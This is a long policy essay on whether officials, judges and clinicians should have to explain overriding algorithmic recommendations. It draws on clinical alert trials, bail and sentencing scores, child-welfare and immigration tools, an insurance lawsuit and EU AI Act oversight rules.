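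The same group tested a much milder alert in Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. The alert warned about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, another combination that can cause bleeding. Clinicians had to respond to it, while the control group saw a commercial alert that required no response. Requiring a response made no difference, as clinicians dropped the order after about 25% of the alerts that required one and 28% of those that did not. A required click seems to have been too little to change what clinicians prescribed, whereas having to make a telephone call was enough to delay necessary treatment.

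Other hard stops have had better results. Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of them in 2018, and most of those that measured patients' health or the care they received found an improvement. Hard stops did better than alerts that staff could override in three of the four studies that compared them directly. But only 11 studies reported on unintended effects, which included delayed care and workarounds by staff. Strom's team found the four delays because it was monitoring for them, whereas a hospital that counted only cancelled orders would probably have recorded a success.

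### Guidelines that are nearly always right

The justification trials tested whether doctors would follow rules that few of them dispute. *Examining primary care physician rationale for not following geriatric choosing wisely recommendations* reports interviews with physicians who overused tests or diabetes drugs more than most of their colleagues. These physicians already knew the guidelines. One said, "we know now not to test women for a urinary tract infection without symptoms". In two thirds of responses, physicians agreed that the harms of prostate cancer screening outweigh the benefits for an average man of 77. Doctors like these already accept the recommendation and only need to act on it.

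A prompt can help in that situation even if it deters good and bad overrides equally. Suppose an alert interrupts 100 orders and is right about 98 of them. If the prompt makes doctors cancel half of the orders at random, it prevents 49 mistakes and blocks one good decision. If the alert is right about only 60, the same prompt prevents 30 mistakes and blocks 20 good decisions. The antibiotic trial resembles the first case. Predictions such as bail scores or forecasts of patients' risk may be closer to the second, where it matters much more whether having to write a reason deters mistaken overrides more than sound ones.

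*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026) describes a trial, now under way, that prompts doctors for a reason on the basis of a fallible prediction. A machine-learning model estimates each patient's risk of an opioid overdose over the next three months. The health system UPMC, based in Pittsburgh, has divided its 181 primary care practices into three groups. One provides usual care, another shows doctors a flag for patients at elevated risk, and the third adds prompts to the flag. The prompts ask for a reason when a doctor starts a flagged patient on opioids, orders a high dose, or combines opioids with benzodiazepines, sedatives that make an overdose more likely. A doctor who writes a reason does not see the prompt again for three months, but if she dismisses it, it returns at the next visit where it applies.

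The researchers expect results by mid-2027. They will compare the groups mainly on a score for safer prescribing, because overdoses are too rare to compare in a trial of about 800 patients. Practices with the justification prompts also get a prompt that recommends naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. The trial could show that the whole package makes prescribing more cautious, but it will be hard to tell how much the written reasons contributed, or whether the doctors who overrode the warning were right about their patients.

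## What happened when judges and officials had to explain overruling a score?

Courts and public agencies have used fallible scores for years, and some ask staff to explain why they overrule one. They usually introduced these rules for everyone at once, so the evidence comes from comparing different periods, or cases on either side of a cut-off, rather than from randomised trials. In the best-documented systems, override rates range from under 1% to more than 60%.

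### Kentucky's telephone calls

Kentucky's 2011 law made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the default by giving the pretrial officer a few words of explanation by phone, such as "flight risk".

Stevenson and Doleac (2018), two economists who studied reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who left jail before trial rose from 63% to 67% after the law. It would have reached 100% if every judge had followed the default. Within a couple of years, the share had fallen below its level before the law. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, overriding the default nearly two thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases, and others almost never did.

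Albright found a larger effect in about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whose judge required no money was initially 31%. It rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Judges still overrode the default in about half of cases.

The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Stevenson and Doleac counted people who got out of jail, while Albright counted people whose judge asked for no money. Suppose a judge sets bail at $500 and the defendant's family pays it the same afternoon. The first study counts the defendant as released, but the second counts the judge's decision as harsh. If the new law leads the judge to release the defendant without payment, Albright's figure rises and the release rate stays the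 same.

Taken at face value, increases of 15 and 4 points mean only about a quarter of the defendants who benefited from the more lenient bail would otherwise have stayed in jail. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different samples and periods. The same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which changed who was in jail to begin with. Albright left those offences out.

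### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright also tried to measure how much of the change came from the recommendation itself. Defendants with 13 and 14 points posed almost the same risk, but after June 2011 the recommendation to release without money bail applied only to those with 13. Judges also heard "moderate" for 13 points and "high" for 14, and defendants with 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the gap in lenient bail between the two groups before the law from the gap after it.

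| Cut-off | What changes there after the law | Gap in lenient bail before the law (points) | Gap after the law (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14) | Risk label and recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6) | Risk label only | 7.9 | 9.9 |

At the upper cut-off, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 got lenient bail, so the increase is about 40% of that rate.

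The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some of that increase might have come from the label. The lower cut-off can be used to check this because the recommendation is the same on both sides of it. The gap there was already 7.9 points before the law, about 80% of its later size, which suggests that judges had been using the label in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates the effect of the recommendation at 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%.

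This method separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction, but not from that of the duty to explain, because the recommendation and the duty began on the same day and applied to the same defendants. A judge who set money bail for someone with 13 points now had to give a reason, but did not have to for someone with 14 points. The 30% to 40% is therefore the joint effect of the recommendation and the duty to explain, and the release figures can't separate them either.

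*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) describes a 2013 order from Kentucky's Supreme Court that introduced a new risk score and required judges to write down their reasons for money bail, where a spoken phrase had been enough before. Some judges simply wrote "flight risk" or "danger". Release rates rose and then declined, as they had after 2011, and by 2015 they were lower than before the first law. Because the new score and the written reasons were introduced together, nobody can tell which caused the brief rise. But having to write their reasons evidently did not keep judges to the default.

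### Who takes the blame

Albright attributes the effect to how a recommendation changes the blame a judge faces for a mistake. When a released defendant commits a crime, the public blames the judge, but a judge who followed a recommendation can point to the legislature that set it.

Suppose a judge would receive 10 units of criticism if a defendant she released committed a crime, and 4 units if she jailed someone. Half the defendants who get money bail can't pay it and are jailed, so she expects 2 units of criticism for setting it. She expects more than that for releasing someone without bail if their chance of committing a crime is above 20%, so she sets bail for anyone above that cut-off. If the recommendation shifts a fifth of the blame to the legislature, she would receive only 8 units for a crime, and her cut-off rises to 25%. She now releases defendants between 20% and 25% without money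 bail, although she has learned nothing new about them.

The best evidence for this account comes from defendants charged with minor offences who scored zero points. A judge could see at once that these people were low-risk, so the recommendation gave her no new information. The share of them given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. That rules out new information as the main cause, but it doesn't prove that blame was. Judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or may not have wanted to explain themselves to the officer on the phone.

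Albright also gives examples of officials discussing scores and laws in terms of blame. Judges in New York City told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, and part of the criticism was that the bail did not match the risk assessment. McLaughlin and Spiess's model has the same logic, except that their official faces an extra penalty for failing against advice, whereas Albright's judge faces a smaller penalty for failing while following it.

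Setting money bail protected judges better than following the default did, which helps explain why they overrode it so often. Kentucky's felony judges are elected, and Stevenson and Doleac note that voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but may not notice when she jails someone harmless. Judges can also safely give "flight risk" as a reason, since a defendant in jail has no chance to prove it wrong. The officer who hears the reason is a court employee who cannot refuse it.

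New Jersey adopted the same score that Kentucky took up in 2013, but its judges had different incentives. Garrett and Monahan report that the state's pretrial jail population fell from almost 9,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's judges owe their posts to the governor, and that two successive governors championed the reform. Garrett and Monahan suggest another cause for the drop, the more structured procedure that the state gave judges for reaching the decision. The state had also overhauled its whole bail system, so the score was only one of several changes.

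*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. Under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, these judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who does this is free to give some other reason when the score doesn't support her decision.

### Virginia, where saying no needed no reason

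In Virginia, by contrast, judges can decline a recommendation of leniency without explaining why, although they must justify in writing any sentence outside the range recommended by the state's voluntary guidelines. In 2002 the state added a risk score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent convictions and whose guideline sentence was jail or prison. The score predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years. If it is below a cut-off, the person preparing the guideline worksheets ticks a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative is usually probation, or a shorter jail term for someone who would have gone to prison.

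Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, explain that ticking the box widens the set of sentences that comply with the guidelines. Suppose the range for a thief is 7 to 16 months. If the box is blank, a judge who prefers probation has to justify it in writing. If it is ticked, probation and ten months in jail both comply, so the judge doesn't have to explain either granting leniency or refusing it.

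According to Garrett and Monahan, 3,396 offenders scored below the cut-off in 2016, and 1,433 of them (42%) got an alternative sentence. Among those above the cut-off, 23% got one, although their judges had to write a reason. Individual judges diverted between 7% and 85% of their low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the median Virginia judge at about 40%, close to the 37% for the median Kentucky judge. The comparison is imperfect because bail and sentencing are different decisions, but if having to say a few words were a serious obstacle to overriding the default, Kentucky's judges should probably have followed theirs much more often than Virginia's did.

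The box did have some effect. People who scored just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. This effect is similar in size to Albright's result in Kentucky, where declining the recommendation did require a reason. In Virginia, part of the effect may have come from judges no longer having to justify leniency.

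Virginia's judges stay within the guidelines in about 80% of all felony cases, and they must give a written reason when they depart from them. That requirement may not fully explain the difference between 80% and 42%. Legislators decide whether to reappoint judges, and since 2009 they have formally considered how often each judge complies with the guidelines, whereas refusing to divert a low-risk offender doesn't lower a judge's compliance rate.

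Garrett and Monahan asked all 161 of the state's felony trial judges whether they should have to write a reason for refusing a recommendation, and 85 replied. Six in ten expected the rule to lead to more alternative sentences, but two thirds opposed it. One judge estimated that each explanation would take three to ten minutes and called this an unnecessary drag on the courts. At that rate, explaining all 1,963 refusals in 2016 would have taken about 98 to 327 hours, or 37 minutes to two hours per judge for the year. That is a small amount of time for decisions between jail and probation, even though judges' time is valuable.

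The reasons would probably have been informative. Seven in ten judges said their area had inadequate alternatives to jail, such as drug treatment, and one reported a thirteen-week wait for a first mental health interview. "No treatment place available" is a good reason for an override, and hundreds of such notes would help a legislature decide where to spend money.

Judges have also long treated youth as a reason for mercy, while the tool gives young people high scores because they reoffend more. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance with the tool would have raised the incarceration rate of young defendants by 15 points relative to older ones. The actual increase was 4 points. Total incarceration didn't change, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also concludes that judges deviated from the tool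 systematically, in ways that suggest they had different objectives. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance isn't making a prediction error, so asking her to reconsider the risk doesn't address her reason for overriding the score.

Virginia's separate score for sex offenders provides some further support for the blame account. A high score raised the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score did not reduce it, yet average sentences for rape fell after the state introduced the score. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than jailing someone who would not have. The researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency they already favoured. Judges might instead have concluded that sex offenders were less dangerous than they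 had thought.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Kentucky and Virginia, it is hard to tell which overrides were mistakes. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study this more directly. When the county introduced its child-welfare score in August 2016, hotline staff saw a number from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the predicted risk that a child would end up in care reached 18, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approved.

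For more than a year, a faulty database query returned zeros for some facts about families, so some scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made.

Staff investigated 66% of the calls that carried the label and overrode it in the other 34%. When the label appeared only because of the fault, they investigated 57% and overrode it in 43%. The true gap between right and wrong labels is larger than nine points, because the 66% includes calls that were wrongly labelled.

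Staff also overrode scores that were too low, which needed no approval. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers visited the investigated families and offered services to more than half of those whose correct score was higher and 15% of the others. The staff who overrode the low scores therefore seem to have chosen the right families, though a social worker's decision to offer services is also a judgement.

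These errors were unusually easy to catch. Staff had heard the caller and could open the same records that the software had misread. If the score was calculated as if a family had no history with the county, but the screen showed several earlier reports, staff could see the mistake. Staff had also learned to screen calls before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer recruits would do as well. The study shows that staff can catch corrupted data, which is a different task from spotting cases where a properly working model will be wrong.

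The Allegheny study also can't show what the supervisor's approval contributed. Among calls that should have carried the label, the share that staff investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, but the score, the label and the approval rule all began at the same time. The rule may have stopped many good overrides that were never recorded. It clearly didn't stop all of them, since staff who needed approval still overrode wrong labels more often than right ones. Probation officers' overrides also needed a supervisor's approval, and they made predictions worse. But those officers often cited facts that the score had already counted, whereas Allegheny's staff had facts that were missing from the score.

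### Poland and Spain, where staff nearly always agreed

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software assigned the category. People in the third category, whom the software rated furthest from finding work, were eligible for very little of the usual support. Counsellors could change the category but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, published by the digital-rights group Panoptykon.

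Counsellors were short of time, some feared their managers' reaction, and some thought the computer was more objective than they were. The official figure may understate counsellors' influence, because a counsellor who wanted a different category could enter a doubtful answer differently during the interview, and the records would then show agreement with the computer.

Poland's government abolished the profiling in 2019 for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that the rules on what data to collect belonged in an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation.

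Override rates are similarly low in Spain. Police there use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. Officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that they kept the software's level in about 95% of cases. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported that staff in Catalonia's prisons disagreed with RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, in 3.2% of cases.

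### Why the rates are so far apart

| System | What overriding takes | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail default | A few spoken words, later written | About 63% (median judge) |
| Virginia recommendation of an alternative sentence | Nothing | 58% |
| Allegheny "mandatory" label | A supervisor's approval | 34% |
| VioGén risk level | A decision to raise the level; lowering is impossible | About 5% |
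| Polish job-centre category | A manual change by the counsellor | 0.58% |

The difficulty of overriding the system doesn't explain this order. Allegheny's staff needed a second person's consent, yet they overrode the system dozens of times as often as Polish counsellors, who could do it themselves. The rates also count different things, since Virginia's covers only recommendations of leniency and Allegheny's covers only the calls with the highest predicted risk.

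A better explanation for how often staff overrode a recommendation is how far it was from what they would have done anyway. Albright's estimates show this within Kentucky, where overriding the default took the same effort for every defendant it covered. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail to 60% of defendants with no points and 18% of those with 13. Adding the law's estimated effects implies that judges afterwards overrode the default for about 25% of the first group and 72% of the second. In Chicago, judges went against a bail tool in 85% of the cases that a journalist reviewed. The tool called for bail in about 5% of gun possession cases and judges set it in 98%, a gap that no plausible form for recording reasons would have closed. Garrett and Monahan suggest that the judges' attitudes to gun crime may explain part of their resistance.

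Polish counsellors might have disagreed often too, but they were junior employees with many people to see, and an override took time without reducing their caseload. In Allegheny, overriding the label saved work, because each call that staff screened out freed an investigator, and the county was already investigating about as many cases as it could. Getting a supervisor's approval took a conversation, which is much shorter than the days an unnecessary investigation takes. For a judge on a bail call, either decision takes about the same time.

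A wish to avoid blame would explain some of the differences. Kentucky's judges protected themselves by overriding a lenient default, while a Polish counsellor who changed a category attracted avoidable attention. But Spanish police officers could also protect themselves by raising the risk level, and they rarely did. In Allegheny, a worker who dismisses a high-risk call may face terrible consequences if the child comes to harm, yet staff dismissed a third of these calls. Requiring a supervisor's approval may even have made it easier to dismiss calls, because the supervisor then shared the responsibility.

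The person who receives the reason also differs. A Kentucky pretrial officer had to accept whatever reason the judge gave, and in Virginia nobody received one. In Allegheny, a supervisor who knew the work could look at the same file and refuse the override. If that review improved the overrides, it was because the supervisor tested the worker's case before the decision took effect, which doesn't happen when a reason is only noted in a court file. Officials using the British Home Office's tool are in a position closer to that of Poland's counsellors than to that of Kentucky's judges.

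Virginia would be a good place to measure the effect of requiring a reason. Its 31 judicial circuits use the same worksheets and send them to one commission, which could require judges in a randomly chosen half of the circuits to give a reason for refusing an alternative sentence. The circuits would differ only in this requirement, not in the recommendation, the score or the judges' exposure to blame.

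## Does asking reasons only of those who disagree make human review a formality?

An official who can accept a recommendation with one click but must explain every rejection may start approving recommendations without reviewing them. The London campaign group Privacy International makes this objection to the Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool. In *Automating the hostile environment* (2024), it asks what would stop officials with a backlog from "rubberstamping" when rejecting takes so much more work. If the objection is right, the official's review adds little to the decision.

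### What an official does with a recommendation

IPIC applies fixed rules to the Home Office's records and doesn't use machine learning. The department first piloted it in 2016. After a year of freedom-of-information requests, Privacy International obtained redacted training guides, which it analyses in its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025). From these and other official documents, it concludes that IPIC recommends people for steps such as removal from Britain, detention when they report to the authorities, and the sharing of their details with other public bodies.

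The Guardian reported that an official who rejects a recommendation has to write an explanation, but according to the guide for removal cases, she answers "why do you want to reject this case" from a drop-down menu and can add detail in a text box if she wants. She also has to update the department's other databases so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again. If she is unsure and puts the recommendation on hold, she has to give a reason for that too, so accepting it is the only choice that needs no explanation.

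Accepting a recommendation also creates work, but later. The Home Office told the ICO that an accepted recommendation takes effect only when staff enter the action in the main casework systems. For example, after accepting a recommendation to move someone to digital reporting, staff have to set that person up by hand. Accepting may therefore take longer overall than rejecting, just as investigating a call in Allegheny County took longer than dismissing it. But an official with a long queue chooses before that work begins, and if a colleague does it, accepting is still easier for her.

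Privacy International also objects to the time limits. In removal cases, an official has five days to reverse an acceptance but 20 days to reverse a rejection, which the group calls another nudge towards acceptance. The shorter limit may instead be meant to avoid delays, because the department waits for the period to end before it acts, and a 20-day wait would slow every removal.

According to the guides, officials give reasons for rejections to help the department find faults in the rules and the data. An official who agrees with a recommendation has no fault to report, which may be why she doesn't have to give a reason on the form. But the reasons have been less useful than the department hoped. Its evaluation of the pilot found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and recommended changing the menu. A programmer can learn as little from that answer as from "Physician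 Approved Override" in the Saudi hospitals.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

The same evaluation recorded an "increased accepted rate" compared with the department's earlier systems. Privacy International cites this as a sign that staff approve recommendations without scrutiny. It could equally mean that IPIC's recommendations were better than those of the earlier systems.

An acceptance rate doesn't show whether human review is a formality. Suppose IPIC makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. One office studies every file and rejects exactly those 50, while another rejects 50 at random without opening a file. Both accept 95% of recommendations, but the second office would accept about 47 of the wrong ones. Someone would have to examine accepted cases to tell the offices apart.

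The guides are better evidence for the complaint. Under the guides, officials should check the records and accept a recommendation only if it is appropriate, but there is no advice on which records matter most or how to weigh them. This is a serious gap for a decision such as detention, because to detain someone lawfully the Home Office has to consider how soon it can remove the person, the risk to the public, and vulnerabilities such as mental illness. An official could fill in IPIC's menu correctly without thinking about any of these.

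Privacy International's complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which gave officials even less room to disagree. It recommended whether someone on immigration bail should keep a GPS ankle tag or switch to a handheld tracker that requires fingerprints several times a day. It never recommended ending the tracking altogether, and the forms it generated had no standard wording for that decision. For about three months in 2023, when the Home Office used the tool in every review, officials ended tracking in 0.9% of cases. They might have ended it just as rarely without the tool, so the figure doesn't show how much the tool's design affected their decisions.

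Supervision of that tool also seems to have been one-sided. If an official moved someone off the ankle tag, a quality checker could send the case back for amendment, but if she kept the tag on, she only received a report with feedback. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023, although Privacy International cites a departmental letter from May 2024 that mentions a recommendation from an automated support tool.

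### The Home Office's reply and the regulator's response

The Home Office maintains that IPIC only helps staff decide which case to work on next. It told the ICO that the tool only makes recommendations, that staff should reject any they consider inappropriate, and that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. The lack of targets counts in its favour, because officials can reject many recommendations without missing a quota. Its reply is weaker on profiling. The department told the ICO that IPIC involves none, but according to Privacy International, the department accepts in its own data protection assessment that it does.

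The ICO accepted the Home Office's description in November 2024, when ruling on which documents the department had to release under freedom-of-information law. It noted that data protection arguments were not directly relevant to that dispute, and it did not examine how carefully officials review recommendations.

Privacy International raised that question in a formal complaint on 18 August 2025, asking the regulator to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with either tool. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was investigating. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* records no outcome. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign group Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the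 tools the Home Office was trying out or using.

The regulator has since reprimanded the Home Office over a different system, Helios, which holds border watch lists. According to ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), inaccurate records had led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks. Under the previous system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes immediately, but Helios users had no dedicated way even to report them. Between 2 and 11 October 2024, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which no longer had the power to change the records. Officials' reasons for rejecting IPIC's recommendations would be just as useless if they went to people who couldn't correct the rules.

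### A target in place of a form

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth, built a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with a database of about six million others. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, summarises 2023 reporting by the health news outlet STAT on naviHealth's internal documents. According to his summary, the company's target for 2023 was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and employees who missed it risked discipline.

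For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average of an employee's cases, she could still allow one patient three extra days, but she would have to cut nearly three days in total from other patients' stays. A Home Office official who rejects a recommendation only has to pick a reason, whereas an employee with such a target could have an excellent reason for a longer stay and still miss the target.

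Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict to deny care their policies entitled them to. The lead case is that of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

According to Potter, the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of those who did won. The lawsuit presents this as a 90% error rate, but the figures don't support that rate for denials as a whole. If the insurer denied care to 100,000 people, 200 of them would appeal and 180 would win, but nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Across private Medicare plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so the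 90% figure is weak evidence about this particular algorithm.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. It has described the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what support a patient may need.

No court has yet decided which account is true. In February 2025, the judge allowed some of the claims to continue, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains that these claims rest on UnitedHealthcare's policy documents, which promise that clinical staff and physicians will make coverage decisions. The case is therefore about whether the company kept a contractual promise, and it doesn't depend on any AI-specific law.

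Since then the two sides have mostly argued about evidence. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the narrow question of whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, but the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in its *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). On 9 March 2026, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) granted part of the patients' request for internal documents. Law360 reports that these include records of whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement.

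The patients also want to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September to submit expert evidence to support that request. In August, their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence about the premiums members paid. As of late September 2026, the court had made no finding about how staff used the predictions.

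### Do officials defer to computers?

Privacy International's objection is more worrying if officials already tend to trust the computer too much. Evidence from real agencies is mixed. Polish job counsellors almost never changed the category the software assigned, while Kentucky judges overrode the bail default most of the time. Experiments can show more directly whether people give a recommendation extra weight because it comes from a computer.

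Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three such experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made a hypothetical decision about schoolteachers, using a prediction and other information that conflicted with it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, both in two samples of 605 and 904 people and in a sample of 1,345 civil servants.

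In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch tax officials, relying partly on a risk algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

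In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found that Dutch police officers were also more willing to trust and follow an AI recommendation if it agreed with their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendation did not increase their trust.

These results count against the idea that officials defer to whatever a computer recommends. They are weaker evidence about real offices, because the participants had no backlog, manager or form to fill in. The comparison with a human expert also doesn't rule out that people rely too much on both. Requiring reasons only for disagreement could then worsen that overreliance, even if officials have no special faith in computers, because agreeing is quicker.

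### Oversight as cover for a bad system

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, has a more basic objection, which would apply to IPIC even if accepting and rejecting took equal effort. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. These policies expect people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it without adding worse mistakes of their own, and he argues that people generally can't. The overrides by bail judges and probation officers that made predictions worse support his argument. The Allegheny staff who caught faulty scores are a counterexample, although those errors were unusually easy to see.

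Green also argues that promising human oversight lets an agency adopt a system that it might otherwise have had to defend on its merits or abandon. When critics complain that the system is inaccurate or unfair, the agency reassures the public by answering that a person makes the final decision. When a decision goes wrong, the official who approved it gets the blame, not the people who bought or designed the software. The Home Office's defence of IPIC relies heavily on such a promise, whatever the quality of the tool. Requiring reasons from officials who accept the system's recommendations, as well as from those who reject them, might even strengthen the false reassurance, because the review would look more thorough.

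Whether a weak check does harm depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose a tool makes 50 wrong recommendations and staff catch ten. If the agency would have used the tool anyway, the check has protected ten people. If ministers approved the tool only because they trusted the check, it has helped expose the other 40 to wrong decisions. Even then, a fair comparison has to include the mistakes officials made when they chose cases without the tool, and Green's critics can reasonably point out that there may have been more of those.

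Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could refuse permission. This test is demanding, but it doesn't rule out human oversight or written reasons. An agency could pass it with a trial in which staff reviewed a mix of right and wrong recommendations, but not with a log containing only the reasons for rejections.

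### What unexplained overrides hide

Letting people override without explanation can also cause harm. Virginia's judges could refuse a lenient recommendation without giving a reason, and they varied widely in how often they did so. An offender before one of the harsher judges had no recorded explanation to challenge. Overrides can also harm one group more than another. In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient bail default for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate risk level.

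Kentucky is a poor example for defenders of the requirement, however, because its judges did have to give a reason, and "flight risk" satisfied the rule whatever the defendant's race. Albright found the racial difference by comparing thousands of decisions, which required a record of each override but not the judge's reason for it. A reason could have helped an individual defendant only if it had been specific enough to dispute.

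Biased acceptances are even harder to find when only rejections require a reason. An official might review 100 recommendations to detain people from one country and 100 to detain people from another, with ten mistakes in each group. She might study the first group's files carefully and reject all ten mistakes, but distrust people from the second country and accept every recommendation about them. Her log would then contain only ten sound reasons for rejection. A supervisor who read it would probably praise her work, although she had approved ten wrongful detentions.

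A better argument for asking less of those who agree is that a recommendation can come with its own reasons, which an official adopts by accepting it. The US Supreme Court took roughly this view in *Rita* when it let judges who follow the sentencing guidelines say little. Having every judge rewrite the Sentencing Commission's reasoning in her own words would be wasteful.

This argument works for the guidelines because the Commission publishes them. A defendant can see how many levels the judge added for a gun and can argue that there was no gun. The Home Office, however, has withheld important parts of IPIC's rules because it says people would use them to avoid enforcement. The ICO agreed that they could and allowed the department to keep those parts secret. A person whom IPIC recommends for removal is therefore told neither why the official accepted the recommendation nor why the case met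 IPIC's rules. An agency that reveals less about its system has a weaker excuse for leaving acceptances unexplained.

### The law on following and departing

EU and British laws on automated decisions neither forbid nor require agencies to ask for reasons only from staff who override the system. Both mainly address whether a person can really influence the outcome, and they leave agencies to decide what staff write down.

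Some American rules try to keep human review from becoming a formality by adding work for those who want to follow the computer. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told private insurers that they could use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay, but could not end care based on the prediction alone. They had to reassess the patient's condition first. In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, a similar bill for employment. An employer that relied primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone would have needed a human reviewer to gather and consider other relevant information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and its author, Jerry McNerney, followed it with SB 947 in 2026.

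The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in migration, policing and welfare, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the version of 27 July 2026, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the danger of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", and to "disregard, override or reverse the output". The article doesn't mention recording reasons for either accepting or overriding the output. A form so burdensome that nobody could use it might breach the duty to make overriding possible, but a drop-down menu is unlikely to.

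Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes it harder to accept a match than to reject one when software identifies people remotely from a face or another physical feature. Nobody may act on the match until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons", but an official who doubts it can dismiss it without this procedure. The requirement need not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these fields could do serious harm.

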